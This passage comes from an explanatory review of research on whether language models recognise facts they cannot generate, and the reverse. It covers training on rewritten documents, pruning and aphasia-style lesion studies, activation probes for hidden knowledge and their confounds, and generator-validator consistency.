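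Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, used models with up to 32 billion parameters, and 36 real documents too recent to have been in the models' training data. Paraphrases helped when batches were small, meaning that the model processed only a little text at each training step. With the larger batches that developers normally use to train big models, the benefit mostly disappeared. This could explain why Allen-Zhu and Li, who used small batches, saw a large benefit, while a 2024 study with much larger batches found that paraphrasing made models learn facts less well.

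Rewriting the documents as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers worked better. Lee and colleagues compared the following kinds of training text using OLMo-2 7B, with settings close to those of its original training. A log-probability closer to zero means the model was more likely to complete a sentence with the exact words of the answer.

| Training text | Multiple choice | Log-probability of the answer |
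|---|---|---|
| No new documents | 34.3% | −16.30 |
| Original documents | 37.2% | −10.00 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewritten versions | 40.3% | −9.56 |
| Rewritten versions only | 42.3% | −11.99 |

The model that saw only the rewritten versions was the best at choosing the right answer, but it was the least likely of the four models trained on the material to produce that answer. The choice of training text can therefore improve recognition while making generation worse. However, the cloze test measures whether a model produces the original document's wording, which the rewritten versions use less often, so the model may have learnt the fact but would word it differently.

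*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes trying this on a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters. Inspired by the biography experiments, the developers added rewritten factual text to its training. Longer training runs at first brought smaller gains than expected, and sometimes did worse than shorter ones, so the developers rewrote a wider range of documents. They list the rewriting among the main reasons for the final model's better factual knowledge, but they also improved how they collected and filtered documents, so we can't tell how much the rewriting contributed.

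A model that can state individual facts may still be unable to combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) again used five varied biographies per person, and its models answered questions about single facts almost perfectly. They scored at chance on questions that required two or three facts in sequence.

### Why might verification need less exposure?

Davidson and colleagues suggest that verification is easier partly because the model chooses between only two verdicts, while an answer competes with everything else the model could write. Suppose early training raises the probability of the right answer, "Hoibalbali", from almost nothing to 0.10, while "quinine" is still at 0.15. With greedy decoding, the model will always say "quinine". But it can already accept "Hoibalbali" as correct if its verdict reflects how much more likely that name has become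 than an arbitrary one. Both tasks would then draw on the same weak memory, but generation would need that memory to be stronger.

They also suggest that errors compound. If each of five tokens has an 80% chance of being right, the whole answer has a 33% chance. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), which followed the Pythia model through its training, provides some support for this. The model's token probabilities showed signs that it was memorising particular passages before it could recite them in full.

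For short factual answers, the first token may be the main obstacle. Allen-Zhu and Li report that models got the first token of a detail right about as often as they got the whole detail right. Sok and colleagues could correct up to half of a model's errors by supplying only the first token. Both results would be unlikely if errors usually built up later in the answer.

Experiments with invented facts could distinguish between these explanations. If the answers were all single tokens, errors could not compound, so any remaining gap would have another cause. Researchers could test the effect of having fewer possible outputs by comparing the probabilities of 2, 10 or 100 candidate answers to the same question. If that effect is important, models should need more exposure to a fact to pick the right answer from a longer list. The candidates should all come from the training sentences, because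 otherwise a model could pick the right one just by recognising a familiar name.

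## What does damage to a language model do to recognition and generation?

Neurologists seldom know exactly what a patient could name or recognise before a stroke. Researchers can ask a language model every question before and after damaging it, then load an undamaged copy and damage a different part. A patient's brain also adapts after an injury, whereas a model's remaining weights stay the same unless someone retrains it.

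Developers also damage models deliberately when they prune them, setting some weights to zero or removing whole layers, often without retraining. They usually rely on multiple-choice benchmarks to check that a pruned model still works, so they could miss damage that mainly affects generation.

### The same questions before and after pruning

Wen and colleagues looked for this kind of damage in Qwen3-8B. Their main pruning method, WANDA, scores each weight by its size and the strength of the signals that reach it on a sample of text. They set the lower-scoring half of the weights to zero. The sample text was in English, which helps explain why accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 points in English but by 21.3 points in Swahili.

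They used 200 questions in each of nine languages. Every prompt contained a passage in the language of the question, then the question itself. In the open version, the model wrote a short answer with greedy decoding. In the multiple-choice version, the researchers compared the probabilities of the right answer and three distractors. They kept only the questions that the intact model got right both ways, and counted how many became recognition-only after pruning. The share was 12% in English and much higher in some other languages:

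| Language | Became recognition-only | Open accuracy lost to pruning | Loss with one worked example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34% | 14.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 points | 7.5 points |

(The last two columns come from a run with shorter passages, so the Swahili figure differs slightly from the one above.)

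Few questions failed in both formats. Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning usually lowers the right answer's rank and seldom erases the answer. For the recognition-only questions, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 after pruning, compared with 17 for questions that the intact model had already failed. Pruning cut greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions for which the right answer appeared at least once in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

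These results are limited evidence about stored knowledge because the passage normally contains the answer. The intact model may have read the date of the Azores' discovery there, so its correct answer doesn't show that the date was in its weights. The experiment mostly tests whether a pruned model can still find an answer in a text and write it down.

The passage also makes it easier to choose among the options. The distractors were answers to other questions and would seldom appear in the same passage, so a model could pass by favouring words that appear in the passage. Wen and colleagues also tried harder distractors, the three answers spelled most like the right one. The pruned model still chose correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.8% for ordinary distractors, and the share of recognition-only questions barely changed. But these harder distractors would usually be missing from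 the passage too, so other names or dates from the same passage would make a better test.

The finding that lists helped only when they contained the right answer may not apply to the pruned model. Wen and colleagues seem to have run that test before pruning, because accuracy without a list exactly matched the intact model's score.

### How much of the loss is real?

The Bengali results don't fit well with the idea that answers are only demoted. Bengali had the highest share of recognition-only questions, but ten samples recovered only 12% of the pruned model's failures there and in Telugu, compared with 59% in Swahili. These percentages include questions the intact model also failed, so they cover a slightly different set of questions from the table. Still, a model that can choose an answer from a list may be very unlikely to produce it. Wen and colleagues accept that more of the loss in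 these languages may be genuine.

In English, some of the change may not be damage. Suppose the intact model got half of the English questions right in both formats. If 12% of those became recognition-only, open accuracy should have fallen by about six points, but it fell by 1.1. The pruned model would then have gained about five points on questions the intact model had missed. Any small disturbance might change borderline answers in both directions, so a fair estimate of the damage would also count the questions that went from wrong to right.

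Some failures may come from the form of the answer. The instruction to answer in a few words was in English for every language, so a pruned model might have answered a Swahili question in English and been marked wrong. A worked example in Swahili would fix that without restoring any lost knowledge. Wen and colleagues also note that the example may have helped by showing the expected format.

The pattern appeared in more than one model and dataset. In the same test, 39% of questions became recognition-only in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 50% in Phi-3-mini, compared with 28% in Qwen3-8B across all nine languages. On a second dataset, the figure for Qwen3-8B was 32%. Pruning with sample text from several languages raised accuracy in both formats but left the gap between them almost unchanged.

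In the smaller Qwen3 models, though, pruning damaged recognition at least as much as generation. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models may store the same information in several places, so some of it survives pruning. They did not test this, and size can't be the only factor, because Phi-3-mini is also fairly small.

### Why choosing survives better than writing

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, found a similar pattern when they removed eight of Mistral-7B-Instruct's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Accuracy fell only from 62.1% to 59.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, but from 27.9% to 2.0% on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with no source passage.

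This comes closer to testing stored facts, but the two benchmarks use different questions, so we can't tell whether the model still recognised the answers it had stopped producing. The damage to generation was also very general. When He and colleagues removed eight such layers from another model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and asked it a simple sum about selling clips, it began sensibly and then repeated "and your" over and over. A model in this state would fail an open question even if it still stored the answer.

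He and colleagues trace the difference to the last step of the computation, where a model converts a raw score for every token into a probability. Pruning changed the raw scores only slightly, but the conversion magnified the changes. This can matter when a model samples its answers. But it can't fully explain the difference under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, because the conversion never changes the order of the tokens.

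He and colleagues also mention the larger number of possible outputs and the effect of early errors on later tokens. Davidson and colleagues gave the same two explanations for why models learn to verify facts first. The number of possible outputs probably matters more than the conversion, because when every token's score shifts slightly at random, the right token is more likely to be overtaken by one of thousands of others than by one of three distractors.

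The same damage could impair generation and leave recognition mostly intact even if both depend on the same stored information, because generation is harder. This is the usual objection to a single dissociation in patients. Before pruning, Qwen3-8B got 90% of the questions right with options and about 47% without them, so choosing an answer was much easier for it than producing one. Wen and colleagues divided each fall in accuracy by the amount the model could lose, and open generation still fell about four times as much (0.21 against 0.05). But this adjustment does not make the two tasks equally hard. That would require distractors difficult enough to lower the intact model's accuracy with options to about 47%.

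### Aphasia tests for damaged models

Other researchers have damaged models to compare them with people who have aphasia. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) took five models with about a billion parameters each and zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer at a time. The damaged models then answered prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a text-only version of clinical aphasia tests, and another model checked the answers for 21 symptoms.

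Between them, the damaged models showed nearly all of the symptoms that clinicians look for, but in very different proportions from human speech. The models got stuck repeating themselves in 43.4% of answers, compared with 10.9% of the human samples, most of which came from people with aphasia. Some of that difference comes from greedy decoding, which makes repetition more likely. The scorer found word-finding difficulty in 22.2% of the human samples and only 0.3% of the models' answers. In a smaller set with symptoms marked by human experts, 50 of 306 human samples matched the pattern of a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model samples did.

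The battery includes prompts about understanding words and sentences, but Roll and colleagues scored the symptoms in what the models wrote, so the results do not separate comprehension from production. Another of their measures, which comes closer to recognition, compared the probabilities that models gave to speech from healthy people and from people with aphasia. The models gave higher probabilities to the healthy speech, and damage did not weaken this preference. But aphasic speech often contains fragments and invented words, so even a badly damaged model might pass this test.

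Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, chose their targets more selectively. They trained two models to imitate people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, found the components that contributed most to this training, and disabled them in the original models, up to 2% of all components. One model, OLMoE, is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. OLMoE answered "How are you today?" with just "Yes" after the damage aimed at Broca's aphasia. The other model replied "You are not an AI model" after the damage aimed at Wernicke's.

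Damage to these components lowered the models' scores on text items from the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, more than random damage of the same size did. This shows that the chosen components matter for language, but not that the models had anything like the two kinds of aphasia. Losing a component that helps a model imitate a patient would not necessarily make the model speak like that patient. The researchers included the battery's comprehension items but reported only a total that combined them with speech, repetition and naming, so a model could reach the same total by losing either comprehension or production.

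### Naming pictures like a patient

Picture naming allows a more direct comparison, because people and models can attempt the same items. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, compared 88 people with aphasia after a stroke with LLaVA, a model that takes images and text. They added random noise to LLaVA's weights, one layer at a time and at many strengths, and had it name the 175 pictures in the Philadelphia Naming Test. They then tested whether patients and the model made the same kinds of error on the same pictures.

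| Type of response | Example for a picture of a cat | Correlation between patients and model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "lamp" | 0.44 |
| No response | | 0.42 |
| Similar in meaning and sound | "rat" | 0.41 |
| Non-word that sounds similar | "cag" | 0.35 |
| Similar in meaning | "dog" | 0.32 |
| Real word that sounds similar | "mat" | 0.11 |
| Unrelated invented word | "bleem" | 0.08 |

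The last two correlations were not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues had predicted this because LLaVA works with written tokens and has no stage that assembles a word's sounds. An earlier study from the same group, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), found that damage could reproduce the mix of errors made by individual patients, except that errors like "mat" for "cat" were much rarer in the model.

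The contrast between meaning and sound is less clear than the table suggests. The confidence intervals for "dog" and "mat" errors overlap (0.17 to 0.46 and −0.04 to 0.26). In Yang and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis, the correlation for "mat" errors reached 0.27 in one layer, though the highest of 40 results will partly reflect luck. Non-words that sound like the target also matched fairly well, even though they seem to depend on sound. Yang and colleagues suggest that these errors happen on words that are difficult for other reasons, and this may apply to several of the matches. A stethoscope is hard for both patients and LLaVA to name, perhaps only because the word is rare.

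The patients and the model never had the same most common kind of error on a picture, leaving aside failures to respond. Some of the model's mistakes came from its vision. It often misidentified pictures of a ball or a rake, which patients usually named correctly. A recognition test would help to separate the causes of error, as it did for RGB, who could match pictures to words he couldn't say. But Yang and colleagues scored only the names the model produced, so we don't know whether it could still recognise the right ones.

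Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, also scored only output, in picture naming and sentence completion. They trained a statistical model to predict the location of brain damage from patients' errors, then gave it LLaVA's errors. In 67% of the naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence conditions, the predicted damage was more similar than expected by chance to the real damage in the five patients whose errors were most like LLaVA's.

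This seems to be evidence about patients more than about LLaVA. If errors predict brain damage in people, any realistic set of error rates should produce a prediction that resembles the damage in patients with similar rates, and a made-up set would probably do so too.

### Can damage spare generation and destroy recognition?

None of these studies shows a damaged model that still produces answers but can no longer recognise them, which is the reverse case needed for a double dissociation. The smaller Qwen3 models lost at least as much recognition as generation, but their generation was damaged too.

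In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) disabled the parts of OLMoE whose loss most reduced its performance on a recognition task, either judging grammar or judging similarity of meaning. The model's writing also got worse, in ways that they compare to Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. The comparison with Broca's is weak because patients who speak ungrammatically can often still judge grammar well, whereas the researchers chose the damage to OLMoE because it impaired such judgements.

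The closest candidate for damage that impairs recognition but spares generation is an experiment in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025). Switching off a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, stopped the model from verifying solutions. This would count as sparing generation only if the damaged model could still find solutions as well as before. Even then, the result would be about checking reasoning rather than recognising a stored fact.

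Researchers could probably create the reverse case quite easily, but it might not show that recognition itself had failed. If they disabled the parts of a model that connect each option with its letter, the model would fail multiple-choice questions but still answer open ones. Its knowledge would be intact, as it is in people with pure word deafness. To show a failure of recognition, they would need to test the same facts with lists, yes/no questions and likelihood scoring, and find that the model failed all of these tests but could still state the answers.

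## Do internal activations reveal knowledge that the outputs hide?

Most of the tests so far judge a model by its outputs, meaning the text it writes or the probabilities it gives to tokens. A model that fails such a test may still have worked out the right answer at an earlier step. To find out, researchers examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes when the model predicts the next token. Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, has 28 layers, and each computes 3,584 of these numbers per token.

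### Training a probe

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from these numbers. To probe for correctness, researchers give the model a question with a proposed answer, record the activations at one layer, and label the answer right or wrong. After many such examples, a linear probe has learnt a weight w for each activation h, and a constant b, which it combines like this:

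P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

Training changes only the probe and leaves the language model as it was. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

Gekhman and colleagues trained probes this way in the 2025 study that included the question about the Volvo B58. They used about 2,000 training questions, mostly ones that the model could already answer, because they reasoned that a probe can learn to detect knowledge only from questions where the model has some. The right examples were the model's own correct answers under greedy decoding, and the wrong ones were other answers sampled from the model for the same questions.

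### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

The same study defines a model's knowledge of a question by the graded measure in the earlier example with four answers:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right-wrong pairs)

In that example, K was 2/3. The model has full knowledge of a question only if K is 1.

The scores can come from any method. External methods use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. Internal methods can use the activations, and the one they used was the probe. They say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

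The Volvo question pairs each of two right answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") with each of four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Whole-answer probability ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. But K does not depend on how large the scores are. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, just ahead of "BMW Group" at 0.065. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would have rejected all six answers.

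The full test had about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who made a product, who wrote a book, and which label a musician recorded for. The probe gave a higher K than any of the external methods in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. Llama's gap was small because asking the model whether an answer was true worked nearly as well as the probe.

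The comparison is slightly unfair to the external methods, because only the probe learnt from labelled examples. Fine-tuning the model on those examples to say "True" or "False" might close some of the gap. The researchers also tested only three external methods, and a better one could exist.

### Right answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

For 56% of questions, Gekhman and colleagues found no right answer among the model's 1,000 samples. They then added the reference answer to those samples, and the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions. Under a stricter definition, which also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

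The 9% is about one in six of the questions that the model never got right. Luck could produce that rate if each question had only five different wrong answers, since a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in six. With 100 wrong answers, the rate would fall to about one in a hundred. A thousand samples about an obscure book probably contain far more than five different authors, so luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases.

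The origin of the answers is more of a concern, because the wrong ones all came from the model, which may have invented some names, while the reference answer came from a database of real people and companies. A probe that responds to real or familiar names could favour the reference answer without using any information about who wrote the book. Adding real but wrong authors from the same database would test this.

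The probe was much less useful for choosing among the model's own answers. Picking the sample it scored highest gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. Accuracy reached 32.0% only when the researchers added the reference answer to the samples that lacked it, so most of the gain depended on their supplying the right answer.

### Hazards in patients' messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short patient cases, 144 of them hazardous, to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked it to identify any hazard and recommend what to do. The model caught 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the first figure from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points.

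AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Chance is 50% and a perfect ranking is 100%. K also measures ranking, but it compares answers to the same question rather than cases from different questions. The 45.1% is a sensitivity, the share of hazardous cases that the model flagged. A model that flagged every case would have 100% sensitivity but an AUROC of only 50%.

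The gap between the probe and the model is still large when both are scored on the same measure. The model correctly passed 84.4% of the benign cases. For a yes/no verdict, the AUROC is the average of that figure and the sensitivity, which gives the model about 65%, 33 points below the probe. On accuracy, the probe scored 96% and the model 70%, a gap of 26 points. Calling every case benign would score 64%.

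The model's measured sensitivity was low partly because of how the researchers marked the answers. They searched each response for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, the measured sensitivity rose to 72.9%.

The probe's score may also be inflated. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell invented messages from real ones would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, already reached 96%, which suggests that the wording of a message often reveals its label. Training and testing a probe on the doctor's cases alone would be more informative.

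### Can a probe learn the task by itself?

A probe is a trained classifier, so its success may reflect what it learnt in training as well as what the model had computed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with probes that labelled each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The grammar in ELMo's activations doesn't help predict random labels, so a probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its label.

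| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

Both probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the more complex one can memorise almost any set of labels. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend reporting selectivity alongside accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so a probe can do well on the control purely by memorising, and the task doesn't resemble natural language. Researchers can also design a control for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes only detected an activation's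 position in the chain of reasoning. It shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 of its main probes did better with the real labels.

Memorisation by the probe is not a serious problem for the study of hidden knowledge, because the probe was linear and could not learn who wrote one book by memorising who wrote others. But a probe can learn a labelling scheme that the model has had no chance to learn. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorted users' requests into eight classes according to what a model would need to do, such as look something up or change a booking. Probes on four models got the class right for 92.5 to 94.8% of requests, but the models did much worse when asked to name it.

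On requests with misleading wording, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 points, so they weren't relying on wording alone. However, they had learnt from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models' prompt contained only four worked examples. Some of the researchers' labelling rules are also hard to guess. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as only looking, even if the user clearly means to book one. The models may have interpreted the requests correctly but lacked the information to classify them as the researchers did.

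### Plausible answers and a misplaced threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from the premises in the prompt. Half did, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, on types of argument absent from its training data.

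Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities. The model answers "YES" whenever its score for "YES" is higher than its score for "NO", which was always the case here. But the difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, and ranking conclusions by it gave an AUROC of 0.887. When Villuri and colleagues raised the threshold for "YES" to a difference fitted on other types of argument, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In an 8B model from the same family, the probe was barely better than the difference in scores (0.989 against 0.980).

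In the hazard study, the model needed a threshold for mentioning a risk, and a badly placed one could explain part of the gap. It can't explain the 40% gap in the hidden-knowledge study, because K depends only on how the model's scores rank the answers to a question. If all those scores rise equally, K stays the same.

Villuri and colleagues also tested whether their probe relied on how plausible a conclusion sounded. They trained a second probe on activations from prompts that contained the conclusion but not the premises. It scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the probe with the premises. Much of the signal therefore had nothing to do with logic. When conclusions were made invalid by adding a negation, the conclusion-only probe scored 0.933. When they were made invalid by swapping the roles of two things in the sentence, it scored only 0.592, while the probe with the premises still scored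 0.915. The model had therefore done some real checking of conclusions against premises, but an overall score would not show how much.

They then removed plausibility as a cue with a maze task. The model read a list of moves and had to judge whether an ant would end up at a given position. The wrong positions were the correct endpoints of other paths, so a position alone didn't indicate whether it was correct, and a probe without the moves scored 0.500. With the moves, the probe scored 0.704 on paths of two or three moves and 0.581 on longer ones. So probes don't always find hidden knowledge, even with plenty of training data.

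The results were least favourable to probes when the models had to write the conclusions themselves. In the 4B model, ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

None of these tasks requires stored facts, because the premises and the moves were in the prompt. But researchers could easily adapt the control without premises to tasks that do. They could show a model authors' names with no question, or with a question about another book, and measure how well a probe still ranked the right author first.

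### Does the probe follow the truth or the model's own opinion?

A language model usually judges its own right answers to be right, so a probe trained to detect correctness could instead be detecting the model's judgement. To separate the two, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models with up to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then judge their own answers. Lu kept the confident judgements and compared right answers that the model had rejected with wrong answers that it had endorsed.

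A probe that follows the truth should score right answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed. Lu used a simple probe that subtracts the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones, then scores a new answer by how far it lies in that direction. He fitted it on mathematics and tested it on films, or the other way round, without using the models' judgements of the answers in the fitting. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for this reversed order.

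Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and for self-judgement. The self-judgement direction still predicted the model's opinion in the other subject, with AUROCs between 0.572 and 0.928. The correctness direction scored between 0.167 and 0.441 at predicting the truth, which is worse than chance. The activations could still have contained information about the truth, because every answer in these tests was either right and rejected or wrong and endorsed, so a probe that follows the model's opinion must score below 0.5 for truth. The pattern held after controlling for the answer's length and probability. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, points out more generally that if two labels always agree in a probe's training data, we can't tell which one the probe has learnt.

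Lu chose these conflicts deliberately, so they don't show how often probes go wrong on ordinary answers. His directions are also averages tested on a new subject, while the probes for hidden knowledge were trained and tested on the same four kinds of question. The probe beat the probability of "True" every time. If it only detected the model's opinion, we might expect asking for that opinion to work equally well. The probe could still be a more precise measure of the same opinion, since a model's reply also depends on how it interprets the question.

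### Comparing a model with its peers

Alternatively, a probe may only detect which questions are easy. In that case, another model's activations should work just as well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used a different model's activations on the same question.

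On the full test sets, probes that read a model's own activations had no clear advantage over probes that read another model's, either in mathematics or, for two of the three models, on factual questions. The third model, Gemma, did have an advantage on factual questions, but its activations also tended to be the best for predicting the other models' results, so they may just have been more informative in general. Because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own activations still had no advantage in mathematics, but on factual questions they closed about 5% of the gap between the best probe of another model and a perfect score.

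The advantage on facts grew in the deeper layers, which would make sense if each model retrieves its own stored facts there. But the advantage is small, and the differences Ashuach and colleagues report imply that even the probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these disputed questions, averaged over layers. They also asked a narrower question than the study of hidden knowledge did. Their probes predict, before a model answers, whether it will be right, and its activations could indicate that without containing any trace of the right answer.

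### From ranking an answer to producing one

Even a probe that passed all of these checks would be doing a recognition task, because somebody else supplies the answer. As in a multiple-choice test, ranking the right author above a few dozen others takes much less information than naming that author unaided. In principle, a researcher could have the probe score every possible author and pick the one with the highest score. Gekhman and colleagues point out that this is rarely practical, since a question about someone's spouse has about 8.2 billion possible answers. Even if it were practical, the researcher's search would be doing much of the generating.

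Supplying the answer also changes what the model computes. The probe reads activations produced after the model has read the question followed by "Volvo Buses". Those words may prompt the model to retrieve that Volvo Buses made the B58, a fact it couldn't retrieve from "B58" alone. As with the reversal curse, a probe can therefore succeed because the model has stored a link from the answer to the question, although generation needs a link from the question to the answer.

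A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Basu and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations towards those typical of hazards it had caught. A gentle push corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 5 it had caught before, and a push in a random direction did about as well. A much stronger push corrected 19 and made it miss 4, leaving three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected.

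The encoding test that Calderon and colleagues used is stricter in this respect, because the model has to produce the answer itself.

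## Can models generate what they fail to recognise?

Models can also generate a correct answer and then fail to recognise it. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, report that ChatGPT correctly answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. Several studies claim that this is common, but some of them need careful reading because the tasks they compare differ in more than whether the model generates or recognises the answer.

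### The Generative AI Paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models learn to produce expert-looking text and images without needing to understand them, whereas people can nearly always understand such work before they can produce it. They ran their tests between July and September 2023 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old.

In their selective test, a model did each task in two ways. In a dialogue task, for example, it wrote the next line and also picked the right next line from a list. Crowd workers judged whether the written lines were acceptable, and the researchers measured human performance on both versions. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing but did worse than people at choosing. Both models did so on seven of those 10.

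This is a comparison with people, and it doesn't show that the models wrote better than they chose. A model that scored 85% at writing and 90% at choosing would still fit the paradox if people scored 80% at writing and 98% at choosing. On one set of captions, the image generator Midjourney produced at least one correct picture in four attempts for 63% of them. OpenCLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, picked the right picture out of two 85% of the time, and people did so every time. Choosing had the higher raw score, though random guessing would score 50%. Because different models did the generating and the choosing, the result shows nothing about what either of them had stored.

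Accuracy depended heavily on the wrong options. In one task, GPT-4 had to pick the correct summary of a news article. It was right 100% of the time when the wrong options were summaries of other articles. West and colleagues then had GPT-4 write false summaries, based on text in which they had swapped up to two names or other details, and used three of these as the wrong options. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 19%, while people remained accurate.

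Random guessing would give 25%, so GPT-4 seems to have been biased towards the wrong summaries. It may have been biased towards its own style, since GPT-4 had written all three wrong summaries and a person had written the right one. A test using false summaries written by people would show whether GPT-4 had really failed to detect the errors.

### Questions about a model's own writing

In the interrogative test, a model wrote a text and then answered questions about it. GPT-4 often made mistakes, and people who answered the same questions about GPT-4's text did better. West and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people would do even better on their own writing.

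The text was in the prompt, so these questions mostly test reading. Some of the examples are also debatable. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then said that one of them, Bob, had sketched it once, which was counted as an error. In another story, Sara "constantly discouraged their dangerous adventures", and GPT-4 said she had discouraged the treasure hunt. West and colleagues counted this as an error too, because the story doesn't say so explicitly, but many readers would probably give the same answer.

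West and colleagues found the usual gap when they set strict rules for the writing. GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its text followed the rules than at following them. One task was to write a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. The gap is computational, because writing such a sentence takes planning and checking it only takes counting.

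### Does a model agree with its own answers?

Li and colleagues measured how often a model's judgement of an answer matches the answer it gave, which they call generator-validator consistency. Because a model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent, they either asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer as well as a right one, or had it choose between its answer and an alternative, shown in random order. Guessing then gives 50% consistency.

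| Model | Average over all tasks | Factual questions | Number puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1% | 89.6% | 66.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 77.0% | 86.9% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4 | 75.8% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Alpaca-30B | 59.9% | 79.9% | 50.2% |

The factual questions come closest to testing stored knowledge, and GPT-4 was nearly always consistent on those. Its average was much lower mainly because of other tasks, such as the number puzzles. In one puzzle, a model has to change one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 to make the total 52. In the paper's example, the model changes 19 to 7, which gives 61, and then correctly rejects its own answer. This counts as an inconsistency, but it fits the usual pattern in which checking an answer is easier than producing one.

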